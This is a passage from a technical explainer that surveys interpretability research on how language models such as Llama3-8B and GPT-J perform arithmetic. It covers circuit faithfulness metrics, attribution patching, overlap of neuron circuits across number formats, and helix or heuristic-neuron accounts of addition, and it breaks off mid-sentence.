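Three heads appear in the circuits for all four operators. Head 21 in layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 in layer 15 to the second number, and head 2 in layer 2 to the operator (layers and heads are numbered from 0). The head that attends to the second number could also pick up information about the first if earlier heads had already moved it there. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked those earlier movements, the circuit performed as well as before, so it doesn't need to start the addition at the second number's position.

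Their evidence that the MLPs from layer 16 onwards write the answer is less direct. Their linear probes recovered the answer well only from that layer on, and the addition circuit has just one head that late. The same-answer experiment suggests the same in other models.

### What the faithfulness score measures

Nikankin and colleagues also pooled the heads for all four operators into a single circuit, which had an average faithfulness of 0.96. They calculate the score from the normalised logit, $NL$, which is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit:

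$$F(\text{circuit}) = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{empty})}{NL(\text{model}) - NL(\text{empty})}$$

$NL(\text{model})$ is always 1 because the full model answers all these prompts correctly, so the correct answer has the highest logit. $NL(\text{empty})$ is the value when every component is mean-ablated.

An invented example shows what the score can miss. Suppose that the circuit, given "36 + 59 =", produces a logit of 19 for 95 and a logit of 20 for 94, and that $NL(\text{empty})$ is 0.2. Then $NL(\text{circuit})$ is 19/20 = 0.95, and

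$$F = \frac{0.95 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

The circuit receives a nearly perfect score, but its answer is 94. A difference of one logit makes 94 about 2.7 times as likely as 95.

The score measures how much the circuit narrows the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit. If the highest logit is also 20 with everything ablated, the correct answer's logit of 4 is 16 below it. In the circuit, the difference is 1, so the circuit has closed fifteen sixteenths of the gap. But the model's answer is the token with the highest logit, so the circuit still gets the answer wrong.

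An average of 0.96 could therefore come from a circuit that answers 96% of the prompts correctly and closes none of the gap on the rest, or from one that falls slightly short on every prompt and never gives a right answer. The second case is extreme, and Nikankin and colleagues present their score only as a proxy for accuracy. Anyone who claims that a circuit adds correctly should report the share of prompts it answers correctly.

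### How little information has to move

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the restricted model's accuracy on the prompts that the full model answers correctly. By this definition, the circuit in the example would score 0 on that prompt.

They wanted to know how little exchange between positions a model needs for sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. In Llama-3-8B, they divided the computation into three stages. During a waiting stage, no position receives anything specific to this prompt from the others. In a transfer stage of a few layers, only the last position can read from the others. After that, the last position has to finish alone. (It may always attend to the marker at the start of the text, because removing that connection ruins performance.)

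To make the positions wait, the researchers replaced the vector $x_t$ at each position $t$ with its average over prompts $p'$ that have the same token there:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t(p') \;\big|\; p'_t = p_t\,\big]$$

At the position of 59 in "36 + 59 =", this means averaging over prompts such as "12 + 59 =" and "80 + 59 =". The average still represents 59 and that the problem is addition, but it contains no information about 36.

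Llama-3-8B still gave 99.5% of its correct answers on sums of three numbers when researchers delayed the transfer of information until after its first 15 layers, so that it happened in layers 15 and 16. Delaying it by one more layer made performance collapse. A test on the otherwise intact model supported this result. Blocking the last position's attention to the other positions in layer 15 alone sharply reduced accuracy on every arithmetic task, and doing the same in layer 16 affected all but two tasks.

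The two transfer layers have 64 heads in total. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one by one, each time choosing the head whose removal did the least damage, and accuracy was still 95.5% when only five remained. The five included head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, which read the first and second numbers here as well. The two studies used different prompts, ablations and search methods but found these two heads doing the same jobs, which is more convincing than a high score in either study alone.

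The two studies don't fully agree, because the addition circuit of Nikankin and colleagues also includes four heads from layers 2, 5 and 14, all within the waiting stage. The averages used in the ablations probably explain part of the difference. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over prompts with all four operators, which erases the operator, so a head has to supply it. Mamidanna and colleagues kept the operator fixed, so their averages already contain it. The heads a model needs therefore depend on what information the ablation removes, and a circuit is hard to interpret without knowing what was removed.

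The result also depended on the choice of ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to keep token positions from exchanging information about the numbers in the early layers, such as letting each token attend only to itself and the starting marker. All four gave a faithfulness of zero, probably because they put the network in states it doesn't normally enter. Anyone who had tried only those four would have concluded that this early exchange was necessary.

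The restricted model also did worse on problems other than the one used to design it. Llama-3-8B kept 85.4% of its correct answers on sums of two numbers and 71.0% on products. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed eight and seven transfer layers, and still kept only 64.7% and 62.0% of their correct two-number sums. On sums placed in a short story about cookies, the full Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% correctly, but the restricted version kept only 0.5% of those answers. The finding that two transfer layers suffice therefore applies to some ways of writing a sum in one family of models.

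In the restricted model, no earlier position can add the first two numbers and pass on their sum. Its success shows that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without this intermediate step, but the unrestricted model might still use it. Some evidence suggests that the two versions work alike. When the researchers applied the final matrix to intermediate vectors and component outputs, the right answer began to appear reliably around layer 24 in both.

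### Keeping components or keeping connections

A circuit can specify connections as well as components. A connection runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Researchers can test such a circuit strictly, by keeping only the selected connections, or leniently, by keeping all outgoing connections from the selected components. Suppose a search selects a head that copies 59, but includes only its connection to the MLP in layer 20. In the lenient test, the head also supplies 59 to every other later layer.

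In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on a copying task rather than arithmetic. The model sees a sequence of random words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold. For each model, they ran the search three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

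In each model, they tested a shared core made up of the connections common to the circuits from all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was about 12% in the strict test and 85 percentage points higher in the lenient one. The difference was smallest in the 70-million-parameter model, at 22 points. These figures apply only to the shared core, so they don't mean that published circuits are 85 points worse than reported. The complete circuits did fairly well in the strict test, keeping at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

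The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B is a set of components, and the test kept all the connections between them, including those among the 32 MLP layers. Its faithfulness of 0.96 is therefore evidence about which components matter, but a diagram of which MLP layer feeds which would need a stricter test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that differences between circuits can be misleading. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, but repeated searches within the same band overlapped by only 39%. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words differently. When the researchers added the connections found in just one band to the shared core, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so those connections were useful for copying in general.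 A likely explanation is that the network has several routes that do the same job, and small differences in the prompts determine which ones the search removes.

Such a result could also mean that the tests were too weak to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same search then found clearly different circuits in these models, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

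The addition and subtraction circuits in Llama3-8B share four heads, but the addition circuit also has two heads in layer 5, while the subtraction circuit has two in layer 13. This might mean that the model handles the operations differently, or it might be an accident of the search. To find out, one would repeat the search with new prompts and test the addition circuit on subtractions. The extra detail in a circuit is useful only if a repeated search finds it again. The copying study involved a different task and much smaller models, so the difference between the arithmetic circuits may well be real, but the lists of heads alone can't show that.

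### When many circuits pass the same test

Large models have too many possible circuits to check them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total, and most were incompatible with one another. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one interpretation.

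It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, which suggests that the problem would be worse in large networks. But the number fell when they trained a network to compute more functions at once, at least up to four. A language model is far larger than these networks and also has far more to learn, and no one knows which effect dominates. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

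A perfect score therefore shows that a circuit can do the task, but not that it is the only circuit that can. A researcher can use any of the 85 circuits as a smaller network that gives the same answers, but needs evidence that distinguishes between them to say how the original network computes XOR.

### What a component circuit can support

When Llama3-8B correctly answers a bare sum, a few attention heads, mainly in layers 15 and 16, bring the two numbers to the last position, and the MLP layers from there on produce the answer. This account is well supported because two research groups found the same heads by different methods.

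This is enough detail to predict the results of some interventions. Suppose a researcher replaces everything the heads deliver about 59 with what they would deliver about 49. If the account is right, the model should answer 85. The prediction doesn't depend on how the MLPs add, because any correct method gives 85 for 36 + 49.

Suppose the researcher disables some of the neurons in layer 20. If the MLPs look up pairs of digits and carry, the model might get wrong the sums that need one particular pair. If they combine many overlapping estimates, accuracy might fall slightly on a wide range of sums. Either method could run on the same six heads and 32 MLP layers and give the circuit a faithfulness of 0.97. To choose between them, the researcher needs to know how the vectors at the last position encode the numbers and what the MLPs do with them.

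## Predicting whether a model can do the same sum in another format

A circuit found on sums in digits may not describe how the same model adds numbers written as words, which models do much less accurately. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 2,000 problems written in numerals, English words, Spanish words and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English. Median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy also drops substantially when numbers appear in less common scripts or formats.

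A model might fail at a sum in Italian because it uses different neurons than it does for numerals, or because the same neurons take the wrong values. At first sight, the results of de Varda and colleagues support the first explanation, while another study from 2026, by Naganna and colleagues, supports the second.

### Scoring every neuron at once

De Varda and colleagues used base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The problems were additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. To find the neurons behind an answer by activation patching, they would have had to run the model once per neuron. That could take hundreds of thousands of runs, since the models of 2 to 4 billion parameters that Li and Subramani examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each.

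Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if a neuron's value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every neuron. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the difference between its values on two prompts estimates the effect of patching that neuron.

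De Varda and colleagues paired each problem $x$, such as "44 + 22 =", with a version $x'$ in which plus and minus change places, here "44 − 22 =". If $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the model's own answers to the two, its preference for the first answer on any prompt $z$ is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

They rescaled this preference to a score $M$ that is 0 on $x'$ and 1 on $x$. The attribution of neuron $i$, with value $a_i$ at the last position of the prompt, is then

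$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x'}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on "44 − 22 =" and 5 on "44 + 22 =", and the gradient is 0.01. Its attribution is (5 − 2) × 0.01 = 0.03, so patching this neuron alone should restore about 3% of the preference for the plus answer.

These formulas don't include the correct answer. The model gets most of the Italian problems wrong, so scoring neurons by their effect on the correct answer would find the ones that could have produced it and miss the ones the model used. Leaving out the correct answer meant that the researchers had to drop every problem on which the model gave the same answer to both versions, so the analysis can't detect mistakes the model makes by ignoring whether it has read "più" or "meno".

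The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the neuron's value. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that a neuron can have a gradient near zero at the starting value but a large effect as its value moves further from there. Attribution patching then scores the neuron as unimportant. To address this, the paper averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27).

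De Varda and colleagues therefore checked their main result with real patching, as described below.

### How much the circuits overlap

For each model and format, they averaged the attributions over all problems and called the top 1% of neurons the circuit. A circuit in this sense is a list of neurons without connections, and its faithfulness plays no part in the analysis. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either:

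$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Averaged over the models, the numeral circuit had a Jaccard index $J$ of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian. Two lists of equal length share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so the English circuit contained about 25% of the numeral neurons, the Spanish about 14% and the Italian about 13%. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so the overlap is far above chance, but each of the other circuits still lacks about three quarters or more of the numeral neurons.

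An overlap of 0.145 is not enough to conclude that the model mostly adds with different neurons in English, because lists of neurons can vary a lot even when the task stays the same. Li and Subramani extracted neuron circuits for the same task with two attribution methods, and the circuits overlapped by only 0.16 on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.145, because they selected the top 10% of neurons for each example and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. A better baseline would be a repeated search in the same format, like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues ran for copying. If two numeral circuits from separate halves of the 2,000 problems overlapped by only 0.3, an overlap of 0.145 with English would look much larger.

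Overlap can still be useful as a relative measure. In each of the 13 models, the English circuit overlapped most with the numeral circuit and the Italian circuit least, which matches the order of the languages by accuracy. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian correlation was not statistically significant. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 13 models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the data don't establish that overlap predicts accuracy less well in Italian. It's also possible that better training increases both overlap and accuracy, without one causing the other.

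*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) had already used the consistency of a model's circuits to predict how well the model generalises, for instance to longer problems. According to de Varda and colleagues, that work varied the structure of problems within one numeral format and predicted accuracy for whole subtasks.

Li and Subramani built circuits from heads and whole MLP layers, and under one of their methods the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on it about as much as ablating another task's circuit. At this level of detail, the circuits for sums in numerals and in Italian would probably overlap heavily whether or not the model can add in Italian. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were much more specific to a task, so de Varda and colleagues had good reason to work with neurons.

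### Predicting individual sums

A model that is usually wrong in Italian still solves some Italian problems. To predict which, de Varda and colleagues added up the attributions of the neurons in the numeral circuit $S$ on each problem:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{i \in S} \text{attrib}_i$$

The loading is high if the neurons that matter for numerals also drive the model's preference on a given problem written in words. Correct answers had higher loadings than wrong ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The correlation was significant in 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models, respectively.

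Low loading almost always meant a wrong answer, while high loading made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it. The model can therefore use the numeral circuit and still fail for other reasons. Loading predicts failure more reliably than success, though in Italian this is partly because failure is so common. Always predicting a wrong answer would be right 93% of the time for the median model.

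To check this with real patching, the researchers ran the model on the version with the opposite signs but gave all the neurons in the numeral circuit their values from the original. They then measured how much of the preference for the original answer came back. This fraction correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significantly in 32. The same number of random neurons from the same layers predicted correctness much less well. The result for individual problems therefore doesn't depend on the linear approximation.

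Another check varied the sums used to find the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a numeral circuit found on 1,600 correctly solved problems predicted whether the model would solve sums written in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, while one found on 400 wrongly solved problems had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. The smaller sample may explain some of the difference, because it makes the average attributions noisier. Still, anyone using this method should find the reference circuit in a format the model has mastered.

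### Where answer entropy predicts better

The researchers compared loading with cheaper signals in Llama-3.1-8B. One was answer entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers. Another was the average log-probability of the answer it gave. They also trained two probes to predict correctness from activations on 2,000 separate numeral problems. A regression with all five predictors assigned each a share of the variance in correctness:

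| Format | Circuit loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three formats and added information that the other predictors lacked. But entropy explained nearly four times as much variance as loading in Spanish and almost twice as much in Italian. Entropy also needs only one ordinary run of the model, while loading takes two forward passes and a backward pass per problem, plus the work of finding the circuit. For someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers in Spanish, entropy is the better starting point, and loading can be added if the improvement justifies the extra computation.

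De Varda and colleagues do not claim to know what their neurons compute. They would calculate the loading in the same way whether the circuit looked up digit pairs or combined rough estimates. An account that leaves out function is detailed enough to predict that a model will probably fail on a given sum in words, provided that many errors are acceptable, but it doesn't show how to repair the failure.

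### The same neurons in a different state

Naganna and colleagues tried such a repair. They studied three Llama-3 models on ordinary equations, word problems and Python code, and searched the late MLP layers for neurons that matter in all three formats. They chose candidates with attribution patching and confirmed them with activation patching, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes their work as a direct precedent for moving activations between formats.

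When the researchers mean-ablated all other neurons in the late layers, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer was enough for addition and subtraction to come close to full performance. When they ablated only the shared neurons, performance fell quickly, while ablating as many random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they don't show whether the formats also share the route by which the numbers reach the last position. A shared mechanism would not be surprising, since researchers have also found an addition module used for numbers, days and months.

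Naganna and colleagues tested problems that a model solved in one format and got wrong in another. They took the values of the shared neurons from a successful run on code or a word problem and copied them into the failed run on the same problem written as an equation. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

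Naganna and colleagues conclude that these failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. If so, finding the fault requires knowing what values the neurons take as well as which neurons are in the circuit, because the same neurons are involved when the model succeeds and when it fails.

### Does the transplant repair the addition or supply the answer?

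Late neurons write the answer, so transplanting their values may simply copy the answer across. Suppose a model answers "44 + 22 =" with 76 but gets 66 when the sum is written in Python. If the values copied from the Python run already favour 66, the model will answer 66 whatever went wrong before, so the transplant would hide an earlier mistake, such as an attention head delivering the wrong number.

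In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) replaced the whole running vector at the last position in Llama-3-8B with the one from a different sum. The model never gave the other sum's answer when Yan made the replacement at layer 16 or earlier, and always gave it from layer 17 on. Yan counts layers from 1, so layer 17 is the second of the two layers in which Mamidanna and colleagues found that the numbers reach the last position.

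Naganna and colleagues copied only some neurons, which transfers less than copying the whole vector, as Yan did. But they also labelled the shared neurons by the simple patterns they respond to. In Llama-3-8B, nearly four fifths of the labels for addition describe the result, such as its range or its remainder after division, and about a fifth describe the numbers being added. To carry over an answer, one would choose the neurons whose labels describe the result.

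The control with random neurons can't show whether the transplant repairs the addition or supplies its result, because random neurons would do neither. Shan reports a further control in which the donor had the same operator but different numbers. If values from a Python run on 31 + 17 could repair a failed 44 + 22, the transplant would have to carry something general, such as an instruction to add. A failure to repair it would mean the values are specific to the sum, but both explanations predict that, because the right state for 44 + 22 is also specific to those numbers. Looking at the wrong answers would help distinguish the explanations. If the model tends to output 48 after receiving values from 31 + 17, the transplant supplies the donor's result.

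Shan's own experiment avoids the problem because the expected answer differs from any answer the donor prompts give. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two matching sequences, the integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p. Shan takes the model's internal state for "the number before 3", subtracts the state for "the number after 3", and adds the difference to the state for "the letter after i". If the difference carries the change of operation, the model should shift probability from j to h. The donor prompts have the answers 2 and 4, so they cannot supply h directly. The intervention also has to come before the layer where answers begin to transfer, which was layer 22 in this model, so Shan used layers 20 and 21.

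Shan specified 36 combinations of wording, sequences and operations in advance and ran this stricter test on them in two separate rounds. Only one combination, the change from "after" to "before" between integers and letters in one wording, passed both. The model first had to perform the tasks reliably, and only six combinations met that condition in the second round, so the low number isn't mainly evidence against shared operations. Still, it suggests that a 97% repair rate doesn't measure how often two formats share an addition mechanism.

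### Why the two studies need not conflict

The studies looked at different failures. Naganna and colleagues repaired failures on equations using code and word problems, and Python writes numbers in digits, as equations do. De Varda and colleagues examined failures on number words, where the model has to assemble 44 from the pieces of "quarantaquattro" before adding. Reddy and colleagues found that worked examples and an explicit mapping of the unfamiliar numerals greatly narrowed the gap in their formats, which suggests that much of the difficulty can lie in reading the numbers.

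De Varda and colleagues found a circuit for each format separately, across all layers, and then measured how much the circuits overlapped, whereas Naganna and colleagues kept the neurons that the formats had in common and tested those. A shared set can be sufficient for late-layer addition even if each format also uses many neurons of its own.

The prompts differed as well. Circuits found only on correct answers are likely to look more alike than circuits found on samples that include the many wrong answers in Italian. De Varda and colleagues found evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B. When they used samples with 80% correct answers in every format, the circuit from each format predicted correctness in every other, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They note that one would expect this if all formats drew on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

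Even a low loading is compatible with the explanation of Naganna and colleagues, because the loading depends on the values that the numeral neurons take when the problem is written in words. If those neurons receive a garbled number and their values barely change when plus becomes minus, the loading falls, just as it would if other neurons did the arithmetic.

A direct comparison would use one model, the same sums in all the formats, and one rule for selecting neurons. The researchers would find each format's circuit twice, on separate sets of correctly solved sums, to measure how much two circuits for the same format overlap. If the circuits for numerals and Italian overlap almost as much, the model probably uses the same neurons for both. Ablating the numeral neurons while the model does Italian sums it normally solves would test this further.

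To locate the fault, the researchers could take an Italian prompt for 44 + 22 that the model gets wrong and replace only what the attention heads deliver about the first number with what they deliver about 34 in the prompt "34 + 15 =". The correct answer would then be 34 + 22, or 56. The second prompt's own answer is 49, so the replacement couldn't supply 56 directly. If the model now answers "cinquantasei" (56), its neurons can add in Italian and it had misread the 44. If it still fails, the researchers would repeat the test with the second number and then with both. Failure with both would suggest that the fault is in the late layers.

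## Naming the algorithm: rotations on circles or many simple rules

Two research groups have studied how MLP layers in language models add numbers such as 36 and 59, and their conclusions seem contradictory. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a definite algorithm, placing numbers on circles and adding them by adding angles. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a large collection of simple rules, carried out by single neurons, rather than such an algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

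### Numbers as waves

The case for circles in language models starts with Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's older 48-layer model GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. They used direct logit attribution to measure how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to each possible answer's logit.

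Many of these contributions rise and fall in regular waves when plotted against the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favoured every even number, while other layers favoured numbers with the right last digit or numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different lengths, showed that those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A Fourier feature is a direction or plane in activation space along which activations vary periodically with a number.

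Long and short waves do different jobs. A wave with period 520 peaks so gently that its height at 107 differs from its height at 108 by less than a ten-thousandth, but it clearly separates 108 from 300. A wave with period 2 separates 107 from 108 as sharply as possible and can't distinguish 108 from 300 at all. To test whether the model uses both, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The model's accuracy was then:

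| Filtered layers | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. This is good causal evidence because the explanation predicts the kind of mistake as well as the loss of accuracy. But this split between attention and MLPs may be specific to this fine-tuned model, because in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the computation.

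A model's ability to add is not evidence that it uses circles. A network can learn addition without short waves. GPT-2-XL, trained on the same sums from random weights, reached 94.44% accuracy without them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when given the number embeddings of a model already trained on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether Fourier structure appears. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

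### A helix with several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same structure in models that nobody had fine-tuned for addition. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the running vectors after the first layer. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers below 100, the vectors also varied roughly along a straight line. The researchers combined these into one formula:

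$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T\,=\,2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

$B(a)$ lists nine functions of the number $a$: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. $C$ is a fitted matrix that places the nine values in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space. With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, and the version with four circles is also called a helix. The period of 100 was included partly because its wave was strong and partly because we write numbers in base 10, so the data alone did not determine the formula.

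To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers patched in the fitted vector instead of the real one. For example, they could run "12 + 59 =", replace the vector at the first number with the helix for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. At the best layer, patching in the real vector for the first number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 on average, and patching in the helix raised it by 7.21.

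They compared this with a generic fit of the same size, which used the nine directions along which the vectors vary most and reached only 6.13. A polynomial with nine powers of $a$ reached 3.09. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix lost its effect, so its success doesn't come just from having nine adjustable functions. Removing the helix directions also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

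### Adding by turning

On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so ten steps make a full turn and only the last digit affects a number's position. The number 36 is at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the same addition gives 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, the position of 95.

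The large circle alone would be enough for sums below 100 if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so an error of 2 degrees gives the wrong number. On the circle with period 10, an error of almost 18 degrees still gives the right last digit.

Suppose that each circle gives every candidate answer $n$ a score that is highest when $n$ sits exactly at the computed angle, and that all circles count equally. For the sum 95, the total is

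$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_{T\,=\,2,\,5,\,10,\,100} \cos\frac{2\pi(n-95)}{T}$$

| Candidate | All four circles | Without period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 94 or 96 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 | 2.81 |
| 195 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Among wrong answers below 100, 85 is the closest rival to 95, because only the large circle separates them. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four solved examples before each sum, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence for circles, because a person who forgets to carry makes the same mistake. The helix needs its straight line because the periods of its four circles all divide 100, so the circles alone represent 95 and 195 identically.

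Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm, after an earlier explanation of small transformers, and trace it through GPT-J in four steps:

1. The positions of the two numbers hold helix($a$) and helix($b$).
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build helix($a+b$) from them.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn helix($a+b$) into logits.

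Restoring 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of restoring them all. Eleven of the 20 carry the helices of the two numbers, five write the answer late in the network, and four do both. Restoring 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of restoring all 28. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum also describes the vector at the last position better than 27 generic directions do, as the account predicts.

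The researchers then tested the account on single neurons. They described the input to each of the 4,587 most important neurons, before its non-linear step, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\;b,\;a+b\}} \Big[c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{Tt})}{T}\Big]$$

with the same four periods and with constants $c$ and $d$ fitted separately for each neuron. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and mean-ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Up to layer 18, the fitted formulas rely mostly on $a$ and $b$. From layer 19 they rely mostly on $a+b$, which matches the change from building the sum to reading it out.

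### A rule for each neuron

Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons. For each important one, they plotted its activity on a grid of all pairs of numbers. Many grids showed patterns a person can name. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers call such a neuron a heuristic.

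*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna and colleagues' study of equations, word problems and code, lists the main types of heuristic neuron. A neuron can respond to a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits or two identical numbers, and some neurons favour a small set of results in division. The pattern can be in the result or in just one of the numbers. Neurons that respond to just one number often pass information to later layers instead of directly favouring particular answers.

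Keeping about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the network, roughly 1.5% of each layer, was enough for high faithfulness. The researchers automatically classified a neuron as following a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule covers exceeded 0.6. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% met this test for at least one rule. That figure depends on the threshold and on the list of rules, which people drew up after looking at the grids.

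Two removal experiments provide stronger evidence because they don't depend only on how neat the patterns look. In one, the researchers switched off all neurons assigned to a rule and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that don't. For instance, 226 − 68 fits the rule "the first number is even". Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on the others.

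In the other experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each sum, based on which rules applied to it. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of heuristic neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore predict which neurons a particular sum depends on, which a list of important neurons could not do.

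Pythia's developers also published versions of the model from earlier in training, so the researchers could check whether these rules had replaced an older method. They found the same kind of dependence at every stage from 23,000 training steps onwards, and the final set of neurons formed gradually.

They conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorisation. They accept the evidence for Fourier features but call it "only a partial view", because many other kinds of feature contribute across the four operations.

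### One neuron on a circle looks like a rule

The evidence for rules is strong, but the conclusion that there is no algorithm doesn't follow from it. Consider a neuron that reads the sum $s$ from the circle with period 10 and has the value

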